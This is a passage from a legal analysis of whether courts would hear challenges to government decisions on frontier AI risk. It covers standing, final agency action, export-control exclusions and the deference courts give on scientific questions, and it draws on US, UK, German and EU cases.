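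He rejected the argument that the added risk is itself the injury for three reasons: risk is abstract, everyone bears it equally, and "imminent" would mean nothing if every risk counted as a present injury. The first reason is weak. People pay to reduce small risks every day, and someone who learns that their house contains asbestos does not regard the danger as abstract. The second fits badly with the Court's repeated statement that a concrete injury still counts when millions share it. The third is a serious objection, because almost every regulation slightly changes somebody's chance of being hurt, so almost anyone could challenge almost any rule. Requiring a minimum level of risk would solve this, but judges would have to choose that level without guidance from the Constitution.

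Public Citizen got another chance to prove its case and failed. For one of its complaints, its statistician estimated that the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Even the lower figure was more than twice the risk of nonfatal cancer in the NRDC case. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected the estimate as unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail for reasons other than low pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which a different trigger would give an earlier warning, but ignored the 39% in which it would give a later one.

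Because these were real mistakes, the judges never had to say whether a sound estimate of the same size would have been enough. They did say they would have dismissed the case outright if they had been following only Supreme Court precedent. The D.C. Circuit kept the two-part test after *Clapper* and used it in *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015) to reject a challenge to new poultry inspection rules. Other appeals courts have been more generous. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit in New York let a man who ate beef sue over his fear of mad cow disease, challenging a policy that allowed meat from cattle too sick to walk.

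### Many accidents or one disaster

The reasoning in the NRDC case depends on each skin cancer being a separate event, so it doesn't work when a single event would harm everyone at once.

Suppose an association has 500 members and a government decision gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5.

If the deaths would come from independent events, such as separate car accidents, each member has a 99.9% chance of surviving. The chance that all 500 survive is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one dies is about 39%. For N members who each face a risk p, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

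Now suppose that the danger is a single disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill all 500 members. Each member's risk is still 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is still 0.5, but the chance that at least one member dies is only 0.1%, because nobody dies unless the disaster happens.

A bigger membership makes the difference larger:

| Members | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death, independent events | Chance of at least one death, one shared disaster |
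|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

By the same formula, the chance that at least one NRDC member would get cancer was between 92% and 98%. Kavanaugh's remark about 130,000 remote claims is therefore misleading for independent accidents, where many small risks can make an injury to somebody almost certain. His legal point still holds, because he was asking whether harm to a particular person was imminent. He was also right about the arithmetic for a shared disaster, where recruiting more members would not raise the chance that somebody is injured.

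If the judge asks whether some member will probably suffer harm, a claim about an unlikely catastrophe will always fail, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. If the judge looks at each member's own risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death counts the same whether it comes from a catastrophe or from car accidents, and it is 200 times the risk that was enough for NRDC. A safety group worried about an AI disaster should therefore rely on the size of each member's risk, not on a prediction that two to four members will die.

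In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an association rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its many members would be affected, and required it to identify a member who would be. The Court recognised an exception where the challenged activity affects all the members. A disaster that would kill everyone fits that exception, so the association would not have to identify a particular member, but it must still show that the danger is substantial.

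### The collider cases

Judges have already dealt with claims that a technology might destroy the world. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued several American agencies in federal court in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border that the European physics laboratory CERN would start up a few months later. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole or an exotic particle that would consume the planet. The United States had contributed $531 million to construction, and the claimants argued that it should have prepared an environmental impact statement first.

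Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008. She held that the American contribution did not make the collider a "major federal action", which would have required a statement, so she did not have to assess the physics. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for lack of standing, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact. It added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and did not control the collider, so the missing American statement could not cause the Earth's destruction.

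Gillmor has since applied the imminence requirement to the federal government. In April 2026 she rejected the government's attempt to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies, holding that a prediction about how an unfiled lawsuit might hurt the government was not a concrete injury, according to ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026).

In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up a German citizen's complaint that her government had not acted to stop the collider experiments, because she had not given a coherent account of how the collider could cause the disaster. The court said that the size of the supposed harm, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from doing so. The claimants in *Neubauer* did better before the same court mainly because no one seriously disputed that emissions warm the planet.

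Under the German approach, the size of an alleged disaster cannot make up for a lack of evidence. Suppose someone alleges that an experiment has a 1 in 50 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths would be 160, which is enough to justify an expensive safety measure. Anyone could invent such a figure for any experiment, so without this rule the most extravagant claims would win.

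*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the American legal scholar Eric Johnson, considers the harder case, in which a judge can't easily dismiss the claimant's argument. Johnson regretted that no court had reached the merits of the collider dispute. A judge cannot check the physics, and most experts who could explain it work with CERN or depend on its results. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also fails, because if the loss is treated as infinite, even the smallest chance of it outweighs every benefit of the experiment.

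Johnson suggested that judges examine the people and institutions behind the safety assessment instead of trying to settle the science. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is likely to change, whether the work could contain mistakes, and whether the scientists have reasons to want a particular answer. The argument for the collider's safety had changed. Physicists first thought the machine was not powerful enough to make black holes. When new theories suggested it might be, they relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate at once. In 2008 they added that dense stars had survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays.

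There is a mathematical reason for looking at the assessors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that a tiny estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument that produced it. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

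Under Johnson's method, a judge who treats every change of argument as suspicious will penalise scientists for improving their work. The evidence from the stars, for example, was better than the earlier evidence. But judges routinely assess witnesses' motives and inconsistencies, and they have no comparable experience with particle physics. The method would suit frontier models quite well, because the developer usually runs many of the safety tests and profits if the model passes.

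### Suing over dangerous AI

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. Hunt was suing a company, so this was not judicial review, but Article III applies to both kinds of case. His *Scientific American* article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, says that OpenAI's products could irreparably harm Hawaii and the rest of the country.

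On September 17, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing. Hunt had said that AI "could" disrupt jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the "potential" to worsen inequality. The judge compared this with the chain of possibilities in *Clapper*. Hunt also had not explained why these harms would affect him differently from other residents.

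Hunt argued that his knowledge of AI safety and years of advocacy set him apart from other people. The judge disagreed, citing earlier rulings that neither computer expertise nor a long-standing interest in a problem is a personal stake. Expertise about a danger does not give someone a greater right to sue over it in American federal courts, though an English court might have given Hunt's knowledge and advocacy more weight.

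The case also failed on redressability. Other companies could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI alone might change little. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which a partial reduction in risk was enough, but the judge replied that Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the EPA, and that Hunt had no similar right. This part of the ruling is open to criticism, because if a partial remedy never counts when competitors remain, nobody could sue any single company over a danger that several create. A challenge to a government rule covering every developer would largely avoid this problem, which is one advantage of judicial review over a claim against a company.

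The judge let Hunt amend all but one of his claims. In October 2025 he filed a new complaint and asked again for a restraining order, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI responded that the alleged harms were still only potential and that barring one company would not cure them, as reported in Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

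Hunt might have done better in Hawaii's own courts, which he said accept technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. If OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, a federal judge who found no standing would normally have had to return it to state court. This route is of little use against the federal government, which can generally have the case heard in federal court.

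A federal judge in California had been blunter in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), another case about AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society but told the claimants they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asks whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster, now that executives at leading AI companies increasingly say their own technology could threaten humanity. Its headline reports the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". The executives' statements are useful evidence because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. If a judge accepted an executive's estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe, each person's risk would be 2,000 times the risk in the NRDC case. But the NRDC figure came from a model of ozone loss and skin cancer that both sides used, and nobody has a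 comparable model for AI catastrophe. A company would say that the 1% was a guess about future systems, and a judge would probably agree that it could not support an order against a current one.

Claimants can sometimes sue without proving the future harm. In *Duke Power* (1978), a citizens' group challenged a federal law that limited the nuclear industry's liability for a major accident, which might never happen. As Legal Planet explains, the Supreme Court granted standing because the reactor at issue would not have been built without the law and would harm its neighbours in more immediate ways. A claimant who has standing because of a present harm may also be able to challenge how an agency assessed future ones. For instance, someone whose asthma a coal plant worsens could argue that the agency ignored the plant's long-term damage.

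Someone who lives beside a data centre and breathes the exhaust from its gas turbines has a present injury. They could challenge a law that limited AI developers' liability if they could prove that the data centre would not run without that law. It would be much harder to connect the exhaust to the clearance of one frontier model, because the company could use the same turbines to power another model.

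## Which executive acts and omissions courts will examine

A claimant who has standing can still lose if the court has no power to review what the government did. In the United States, people who challenge a federal decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that allows lawsuits against agencies even where no other law does. Much government action falls outside the APA, and government lawyers often argue that a decision is not covered before they defend the decision itself.

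### Final agency action

The APA covers "agency action", which includes rules, orders, licences and failures to act. The Supreme Court reads the phrase to mean particular decisions. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged a federal "land withdrawal review program". The Court held that this was a name officials had sometimes used for their continuing work on the status of public land, not a single decision. Somebody who objects to federal AI policy as a whole would likewise have to challenge a particular decision within it.

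The decision must also be final. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dominant test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have completed its decision-making, so a draft or a tentative view doesn't count, and the decision must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had recommended minimum water levels in reservoirs that supplied Oregon ranchers, to protect two endangered species of fish. The ranchers sued, and the government said that the Service had only advised the agency that ran the reservoirs. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because that agency could lawfully harm some of the fish if it followed the advice and risked penalties if it didn't. It took a similar view in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), after the Corps found that land where three companies wanted to mine peat contained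 protected waters. The finding didn't order anyone to do anything, but it denied the companies the five years of protection from federal enforcement that the opposite finding would have given them.

These cases suggest when a safety group could challenge the clearance of an AI model. If passing a government test protected the developer from liability, the result would have legal consequences and would probably be final. If officials merely told the developer that they had no concerns, that statement probably would not be final.

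Courts usually do not review guidance that binds nobody. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the second part of the *Bennett* test because it effectively stops courts from reviewing guidance until the agency enforces it. A company can fight the enforcement action when it comes, but people who think the guidance is too lax may never get a chance to challenge it, because an agency that follows lax guidance brings no enforcement action.

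Voluntary schemes may also leave developers with nothing to challenge in court. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may choose to give the government early access to certain frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing but does not specify what happens to developers that stay out. If an agency began to penalise those developers, they could challenge the penalties.

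An informal announcement can be final enough for a court to review. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Government lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he could not have meant this literally because he had no such power. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) because it would let an agency avoid review by exceeding its authority. She found the announcement final because it took effect at once and the department could quietly stop hiring contractors who disobeyed.

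### Acts of the President

The President is not an agency, so nobody can use the APA to challenge an executive order itself. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the President, because Congress had not expressly included the President. Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The department's figures were not final, since the President still had to send them to Congress, and the President's own step was outside the APA. Claimants could still argue that the President had violated the Constitution.

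In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that the government had violated the base-closure statute and that a President who exceeds the authority a statute grants also violates the Constitution. The Court held that not every breach of a statute is a constitutional violation, and that courts cannot review a decision that Congress has left to the President's discretion.

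These two rulings give the government a way to avoid review. If Congress let an expert agency recommend whether to allow a frontier model and left the decision to the President, the recommendation would not be final and the President's decision would not be agency action, so a claimant would need a constitutional argument or a clear limit in the statute.

But a President usually needs officials to carry out an order, and claimants can sue those officials. In 1952 steel companies defeated President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer. In the Anthropic case, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but his instruction was reviewable at only some of them. According to MeriTalk, Lin ruled against eight agencies besides the Pentagon that had issued final orders ending their use, but not against others, including the Commerce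 Department, where the record showed no final action.

### Decisions left to an agency's discretion

The APA also excludes from judicial review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. The main example is a decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency, like a prosecutor, must decide how to spend limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

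A claimant can overcome the presumption if the statute specifies when the agency is to enforce it. The Court also left open whether a claimant could challenge a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's statutory duties. A single refusal to investigate an AI company would almost certainly not qualify.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but objected to the presumption. He pointed out that governments created regulatory agencies partly because failing to act can do as much damage as coercion. His objection is strongest where harm is diffuse, because the people an agency fails to protect have a harder time suing than a company it restrains. The Court's concern about resources is still valid, because a judge who orders one investigation takes staff from another that the judge knows nothing about.

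Officials also have wide freedom in what they buy. Under *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the government can generally choose its own suppliers, as a private business can. A losing bidder can contest a contract award in the Court of Federal Claims, but a citizen who distrusts the software an agency has bought has no similar right. The citizen is better off challenging what the agency does with the software, such as a decision to stop someone's benefits.

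### When an agency does nothing

The APA allows courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance used this provision to sue over the Bureau of Land Management's failure to stop off-road vehicles from damaging federal land in Utah. The Bureau had a legal duty to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can order only a discrete step that the law requires, and this duty left the Bureau to decide how to meet it. Justice Scalia wrote that judges would otherwise end up supervising the daily work of agencies.

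A court could not enforce an instruction from Congress that an agency "promote the safe development of AI". If Congress told the agency to publish a testing standard by 1 March, a court could order it to publish one, but could not decide what the standard should contain.

Where no such duty exists, claimants can create a decision to challenge by petitioning an agency to make a rule. The APA lets anyone do this, and courts can review a refusal, which is how Massachusetts was able to challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court distinguished *Chaney* because agencies refuse such petitions less often than they decline to enforce, usually do so for legal reasons, and must explain the refusals publicly. But it said review of these refusals should be extremely limited.

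When an agency does not answer, courts give it a great deal of time, but not unlimited time. In 2009 campaigners petitioned the EPA for stricter standards on lead in paint and dust. The EPA agreed to act but had proposed no rule by 2017, when the Ninth Circuit gave it 90 days to propose one.

A petition helps only if the agency already has power over the subject. An agency with no statutory authority over frontier models can lawfully refuse for that reason, after the claimant has spent years on the petition.

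### The export control exclusion

Congress has placed export controls, an important power over AI, almost entirely outside the APA. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A customer sued, but the case ended without a ruling after the government rescinded the directive (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

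Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the 2018 Act from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review, public comment on proposed rules, and petitions for new rules. The two exceptions to this exemption mainly concern penalties for people accused of breaking the rules. A safety group therefore can't use the Massachusetts route to demand tighter export rules for AI models.

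Claimants can still argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers, but this is much harder to win than an APA claim. Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Katsas (2022) explained the test in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, western China. The Commerce Department alleged that the company used the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and put it on the Entity List, which bars foreign companies from receiving most American exports. The company denied the allegation.

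Changji argued that the Act's provision on the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. That would have been a respectable argument in an APA case, but Changji brought an *ultra vires* claim. Katsas quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. To succeed, the company had to show that Congress had not expressly ruled out all review, that it had no other way to bring the claim, and that the department had plainly violated a specific and mandatory prohibition. It failed the last requirement because the Act also lets the department take other necessary action and does not clearly forbid listing a company over human rights.

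Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that one current policy violates such a prohibition. The Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, at first 15% and later 25%. The Act says that "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export licence. The government can reply that it collects the 25% as a customs duty when the chips pass through the United States, not as a licence fee. Dong answers that the duty exists only because the government requires the chips to take that route. The argument is good, but a judge would have to look past the form of the charge to accept it, so the breach is less clear than the wording of the Act suggests.

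The June letter to Anthropic would be harder to attack as *ultra vires*. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that a person who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code, so the developer has not "released" technology as the department's own regulations use the word. That argument might well succeed under the APA, but Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all.

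Constitutional claims also survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The governing statute gave the agency's director almost unlimited discretion over staff. The Supreme Court barred the employee's APA claim but let his constitutional claims proceed, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to exclude those. Claims that courts agree to hear can still fail. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx argued that the department's export rules denied it due process because it could not inspect every parcel for banned exports, and that the rules exceeded the department's powers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments.

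Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, used the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to challenge its blacklisting by the Defense Department, and in 2021 a judge suspended the listing because the department's reasons were too thin. The Commerce Department's list is governed by a different law, and *Contrary to National Security* explains that companies on it cannot rely on the APA's requirements. Moloney (2025) wants the officials who compile that list to give companies fact-based reasons anyway.

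The claims that survive are most useful to companies. The possible claimants Dong identifies are chipmakers, cloud providers, AI developers, their customers and trade associations, and states that tax them. A person who fears that an exported model will help someone build a weapon would rarely have a due process claim, and would have to identify a specific prohibition that the department had violated.

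### Political questions and national security

American courts also refuse to decide "political questions". Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), these include issues that the Constitution gives to another branch and issues for which judges have no workable legal standard. Disagreement among politicians does not by itself prevent courts from deciding a question. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine to claims by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, because deciding them would have required the court to judge whether the attack was justified.

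Courts can decide what a statute means even if the answer affects foreign relations. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups argued that Congress had obliged the Commerce Secretary to certify Japan for exceeding whaling quotas, which would have led to sanctions. The government argued that this was a matter for diplomats. The Supreme Court decided the case because interpreting statutes is ordinary work for judges, and then ruled against the groups. A court could probably decide, then, whether a statute required safety testing before the United States shared a frontier model with an ally, although whether to share the model is probably a political question.

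In security cases, the government more often wins because courts defer to it. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not examine the reasons for the denial. The Court treated predicting who might leak secrets as a judgment for the executive, unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise.

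Lower courts have extended this caution well beyond security clearances. *Egan* was narrower, because it concerned a clearance, which nobody has a right to, and an administrative board whose powers came from a statute.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a presidential proclamation restricting entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The Court assumed without deciding that it could review the statutory claim. It also considered Trump's earlier calls for a ban on Muslims, but concluded that the restrictions could reasonably rest on a security reason unrelated to religion. Officials had reviewed other countries' information-sharing before the proclamation, which gave the government a record to rely on.

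Deference makes an *ultra vires* claim harder to win. In the Changji case, Katsas said that judges owe the executive an extra layer of deference when it interprets statutes on foreign policy and security. But deference does not always decide the case. Lin gave the Pentagon maximum deference and still ruled against it, because she found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel Pentagon decision under a statute that defines risk more broadly, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

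Secrecy can keep people from bringing a case. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which AI models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers will receive results only "as appropriate" and have limited ability to challenge a designation. The public may never learn that a model was designated.

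### Britain

English judges have no fixed test of finality like the one in *Bennett*, and they can review ministers' decisions directly, including the prime minister's. But until the 1980s it was uncertain whether they could review the use of the prerogative, the powers ministers inherited from the Crown and exercise without a statute.

*Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service* (1985), known as the GCHQ case, arose after Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without consulting them. The House of Lords held that whether a court can review a power depends on the power's subject matter, not its source. Lord Roskill listed subjects he thought unsuitable for judges, such as making treaties, defending the country and granting honours.

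The unions had a legitimate expectation of consultation and would have won on that basis if the government had not produced evidence that consulting them might provoke strikes that endangered security. The judges required some evidence that security really was the reason. Once they had it, they left ministers to decide whether security outweighed fairness.

Later judges have reviewed security decisions more closely when they could examine how ministers reached them. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled the licensing process unlawful because ministers had not tried to assess whether earlier attacks had broken international humanitarian law. Ministers made the assessment and resumed licensing, and the High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023. An American group could not have brought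 an ordinary APA claim of this kind against a licence under the 2018 Act.

British courts read clauses that exclude review very narrowly. In *Privacy International* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a ruling by the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, although a statute said that no court could question the tribunal's decisions. Parliament can still exclude review with clear enough words, as it did in 2022 for most refusals by the Upper Tribunal to hear an appeal.

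### The European Union

Article 275 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union denies the Court of Justice jurisdiction over the EU's common foreign and security policy, except that people and companies can challenge sanctions imposed on them.

The Court has kept the exclusion narrow. In *KS and KD* (2024), relatives of people who were killed or disappeared in Kosovo in 1999 complained that an EU mission had failed to investigate properly. The Court held that it could not review political or strategic choices, such as what resources to give the mission, but could review other acts and omissions, including any failure to staff the mission's human rights panel properly.

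Courts can review EU export controls. The EU adopted its rules on goods with both civilian and military uses as trade policy, so Article 275 doesn't apply to them. National authorities issue the licences, and national courts review those decisions. A claimant would have to deal with national standing rules and judges' caution about security, but not with a general exclusion like section 4821.

### Five kinds of AI decision

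The table applies the American rules to decisions about AI, assuming that the claimant has standing.

| Act | Likely reviewability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order, such as a ban on selling a model | Usually reviewable | It is final and has legal consequences. If the government uses its export powers, only constitutional claims and clear breaches of a statutory prohibition survive. |
| Voluntary framework for testing models | Usually not reviewable | Nobody has to take part, so it has no legal consequences unless an agency attaches a benefit or penalty to it. |
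| Procurement choice | Reviewable for bidders, seldom for anyone else | The government can generally choose its suppliers, but it can't use that freedom to break a statute or the Constitution. |
| Secret designation of a model | Doubtful, and hard to challenge in practice | It may have no legal effect by itself, the evidence is classified, and judges defer on security. The public may not know about it. |
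| Failure to regulate | Reviewable only in limited cases | The law must require a specific step, or the agency must have refused a petition for a rule or taken unreasonably long to answer one. |

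## The legal grounds for a challenge and how closely judges examine technical risk

A claimant with standing and a reviewable act still has to show that the government broke a legal rule. A statute may forbid the decision or require some step before it. Even where a statute leaves the choice to officials, courts must set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions under the APA. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should first decide for themselves whether a statute authorises the decision, and only then ask whether the agency's reasons were good enough. The order matters because judges defer to the agency much more on the second question.

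### Who decides what the statute means

From 1984 to 2024, a federal court that found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had sued because a federal agency made them pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats, although the statute did not clearly say that it could. Six justices held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress may still give an agency discretion, and judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

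*Loper Bright* helps companies more than it helps people who want stricter regulation. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a decades-old statute would have to convince a judge that the statute covers them. A safety group could also benefit if an agency wrongly denied having a power, as the EPA did over greenhouse gases. But a group that thinks an agency was too lax usually objects to how the agency judged a risk, and *Loper Bright* did not change how courts review that.

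### Giving reasons

The leading case on an agency's reasons for a decision concerns car safety. Federal rules had required seat belts since 1967, but too few people fastened them. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or belts that fasten automatically. Its road safety agency thought this could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the agency cancelled the order before it took effect. By then carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of them, so the agency doubted that the order was worth its $1 billion cost.

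Insurers, who pay for road injuries and so had a financial stake that few individual motorists had, challenged the cancellation and won. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence
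- gave an explanation too implausible to count as expert judgment.

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since people who don't bother to fasten a belt may not bother to detach one either. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by the other three, thought the agency had adequately explained its decision on belts and that a change of administration was a reasonable ground for reappraising a rule.

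The carmakers had argued that cancelling a safety rule should be as easy to defend as never making one. The Court disagreed, because an agency that reverses itself must explain why its earlier judgment no longer holds. This requirement helps only people who benefit from an existing rule. The Court also refused to supply reasons the agency had not given. Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. It had practical results, as the department issued a new rule in 1984 and Congress later made airbags compulsory.

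Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same Court had been much more lenient in a case about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its power plant licensing boards to assume that waste would never leak from a sealed underground store. The Commission admitted that water might get in, for instance after an earthquake or a meteor strike, but thought the country would probably find a suitable site in salt beds. The NRDC, the environmental group from the methyl bromide case, objected that putting zero in the official table kept the boards from weighing this uncertainty.

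In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to none to reject a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that a permanent store for nuclear waste would leak nothing once sealed. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and compensated for it by overestimating leaks before sealing. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The Court approved the way the Commission reached its prediction but did not endorse the prediction itself. More than 40 years later, the United States still has no permanent store for waste from its power plants, so the Commission was too optimistic at least about finding a site.

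Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, writes that judges arguably defer to agencies most on scientific questions. In practice, an agency will usually win if it identifies a danger and explains why it thinks the danger is small, even if many scientists disagree. It is much more likely to lose if it never mentions the danger.

### Studying the risk before acting

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. NEPA does not require the agency to choose the safest option. It can approve a dam even after concluding in its statement that the dam will ruin a valley, provided no other law forbids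 this.

This duty suits diffuse risks because, as in *Greenpeace Nordic*, a claimant who has standing need only show that the agency failed to study the harm properly. Judges at first enforced it strictly. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit told the Atomic Energy Commission to follow each procedural step (*Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). Two years later it made the Commission assess its whole programme for a new type of reactor, as well as the individual test projects (*Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

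### The Amchitka test

In the summer of 1971, eight environmental groups sued to stop the same Commission from exploding a five-megaton warhead under Amchitka, an Alaskan island. Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) counts seven rulings in just over two months. The trial judge dismissed the case in August without giving reasons. The D.C. Circuit revived it in October, holding that an impact statement must at least mention the opposing views of responsible scientists.

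The groups also wanted government memoranda from a separate, secret review of the test. The judge released some of them five days before the explosion. In its public statement, the Commission had said that radioactive water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, had warned that the water might get there within 10 years, at perhaps 100,000 times the permitted concentration. Train also thought the explosion might set off a large earthquake.

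Three days before the test, the D.C. Circuit said there was a substantial question whether the test was legal, but that it had too little time to resolve the technical dispute. It had already declined to weigh the environmental claim against national security, about which it had little information. On the morning of 6 November, the U.S. Supreme Court voted four to three not to stop the test, without giving reasons, and the warhead exploded that afternoon. Justice William Douglas, who wanted to stop the test, published a list of apparent defects in the environmental impact statement.

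There was no great earthquake or tidal wave, but the judges could not have known that beforehand. The Commission had much of the advantage because it held the evidence and chose the date, which it announced only hours before an appeal hearing. A developer's launch date could put judges under similar pressure, even if none of the evidence were classified.

### Bacteria in a potato field

In the 1980s, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had genetically altered. The natural strain helps frost form on leaves, and they hoped the altered strain would displace it and protect the plants. The university needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it received NIH research money. An advisory committee first supported the experiment by 7 votes to 5, then by 19 to 0 after the scientists cut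 the number of sites from six to one. The experiment would have been the first planned release of engineered bacteria into the open air.

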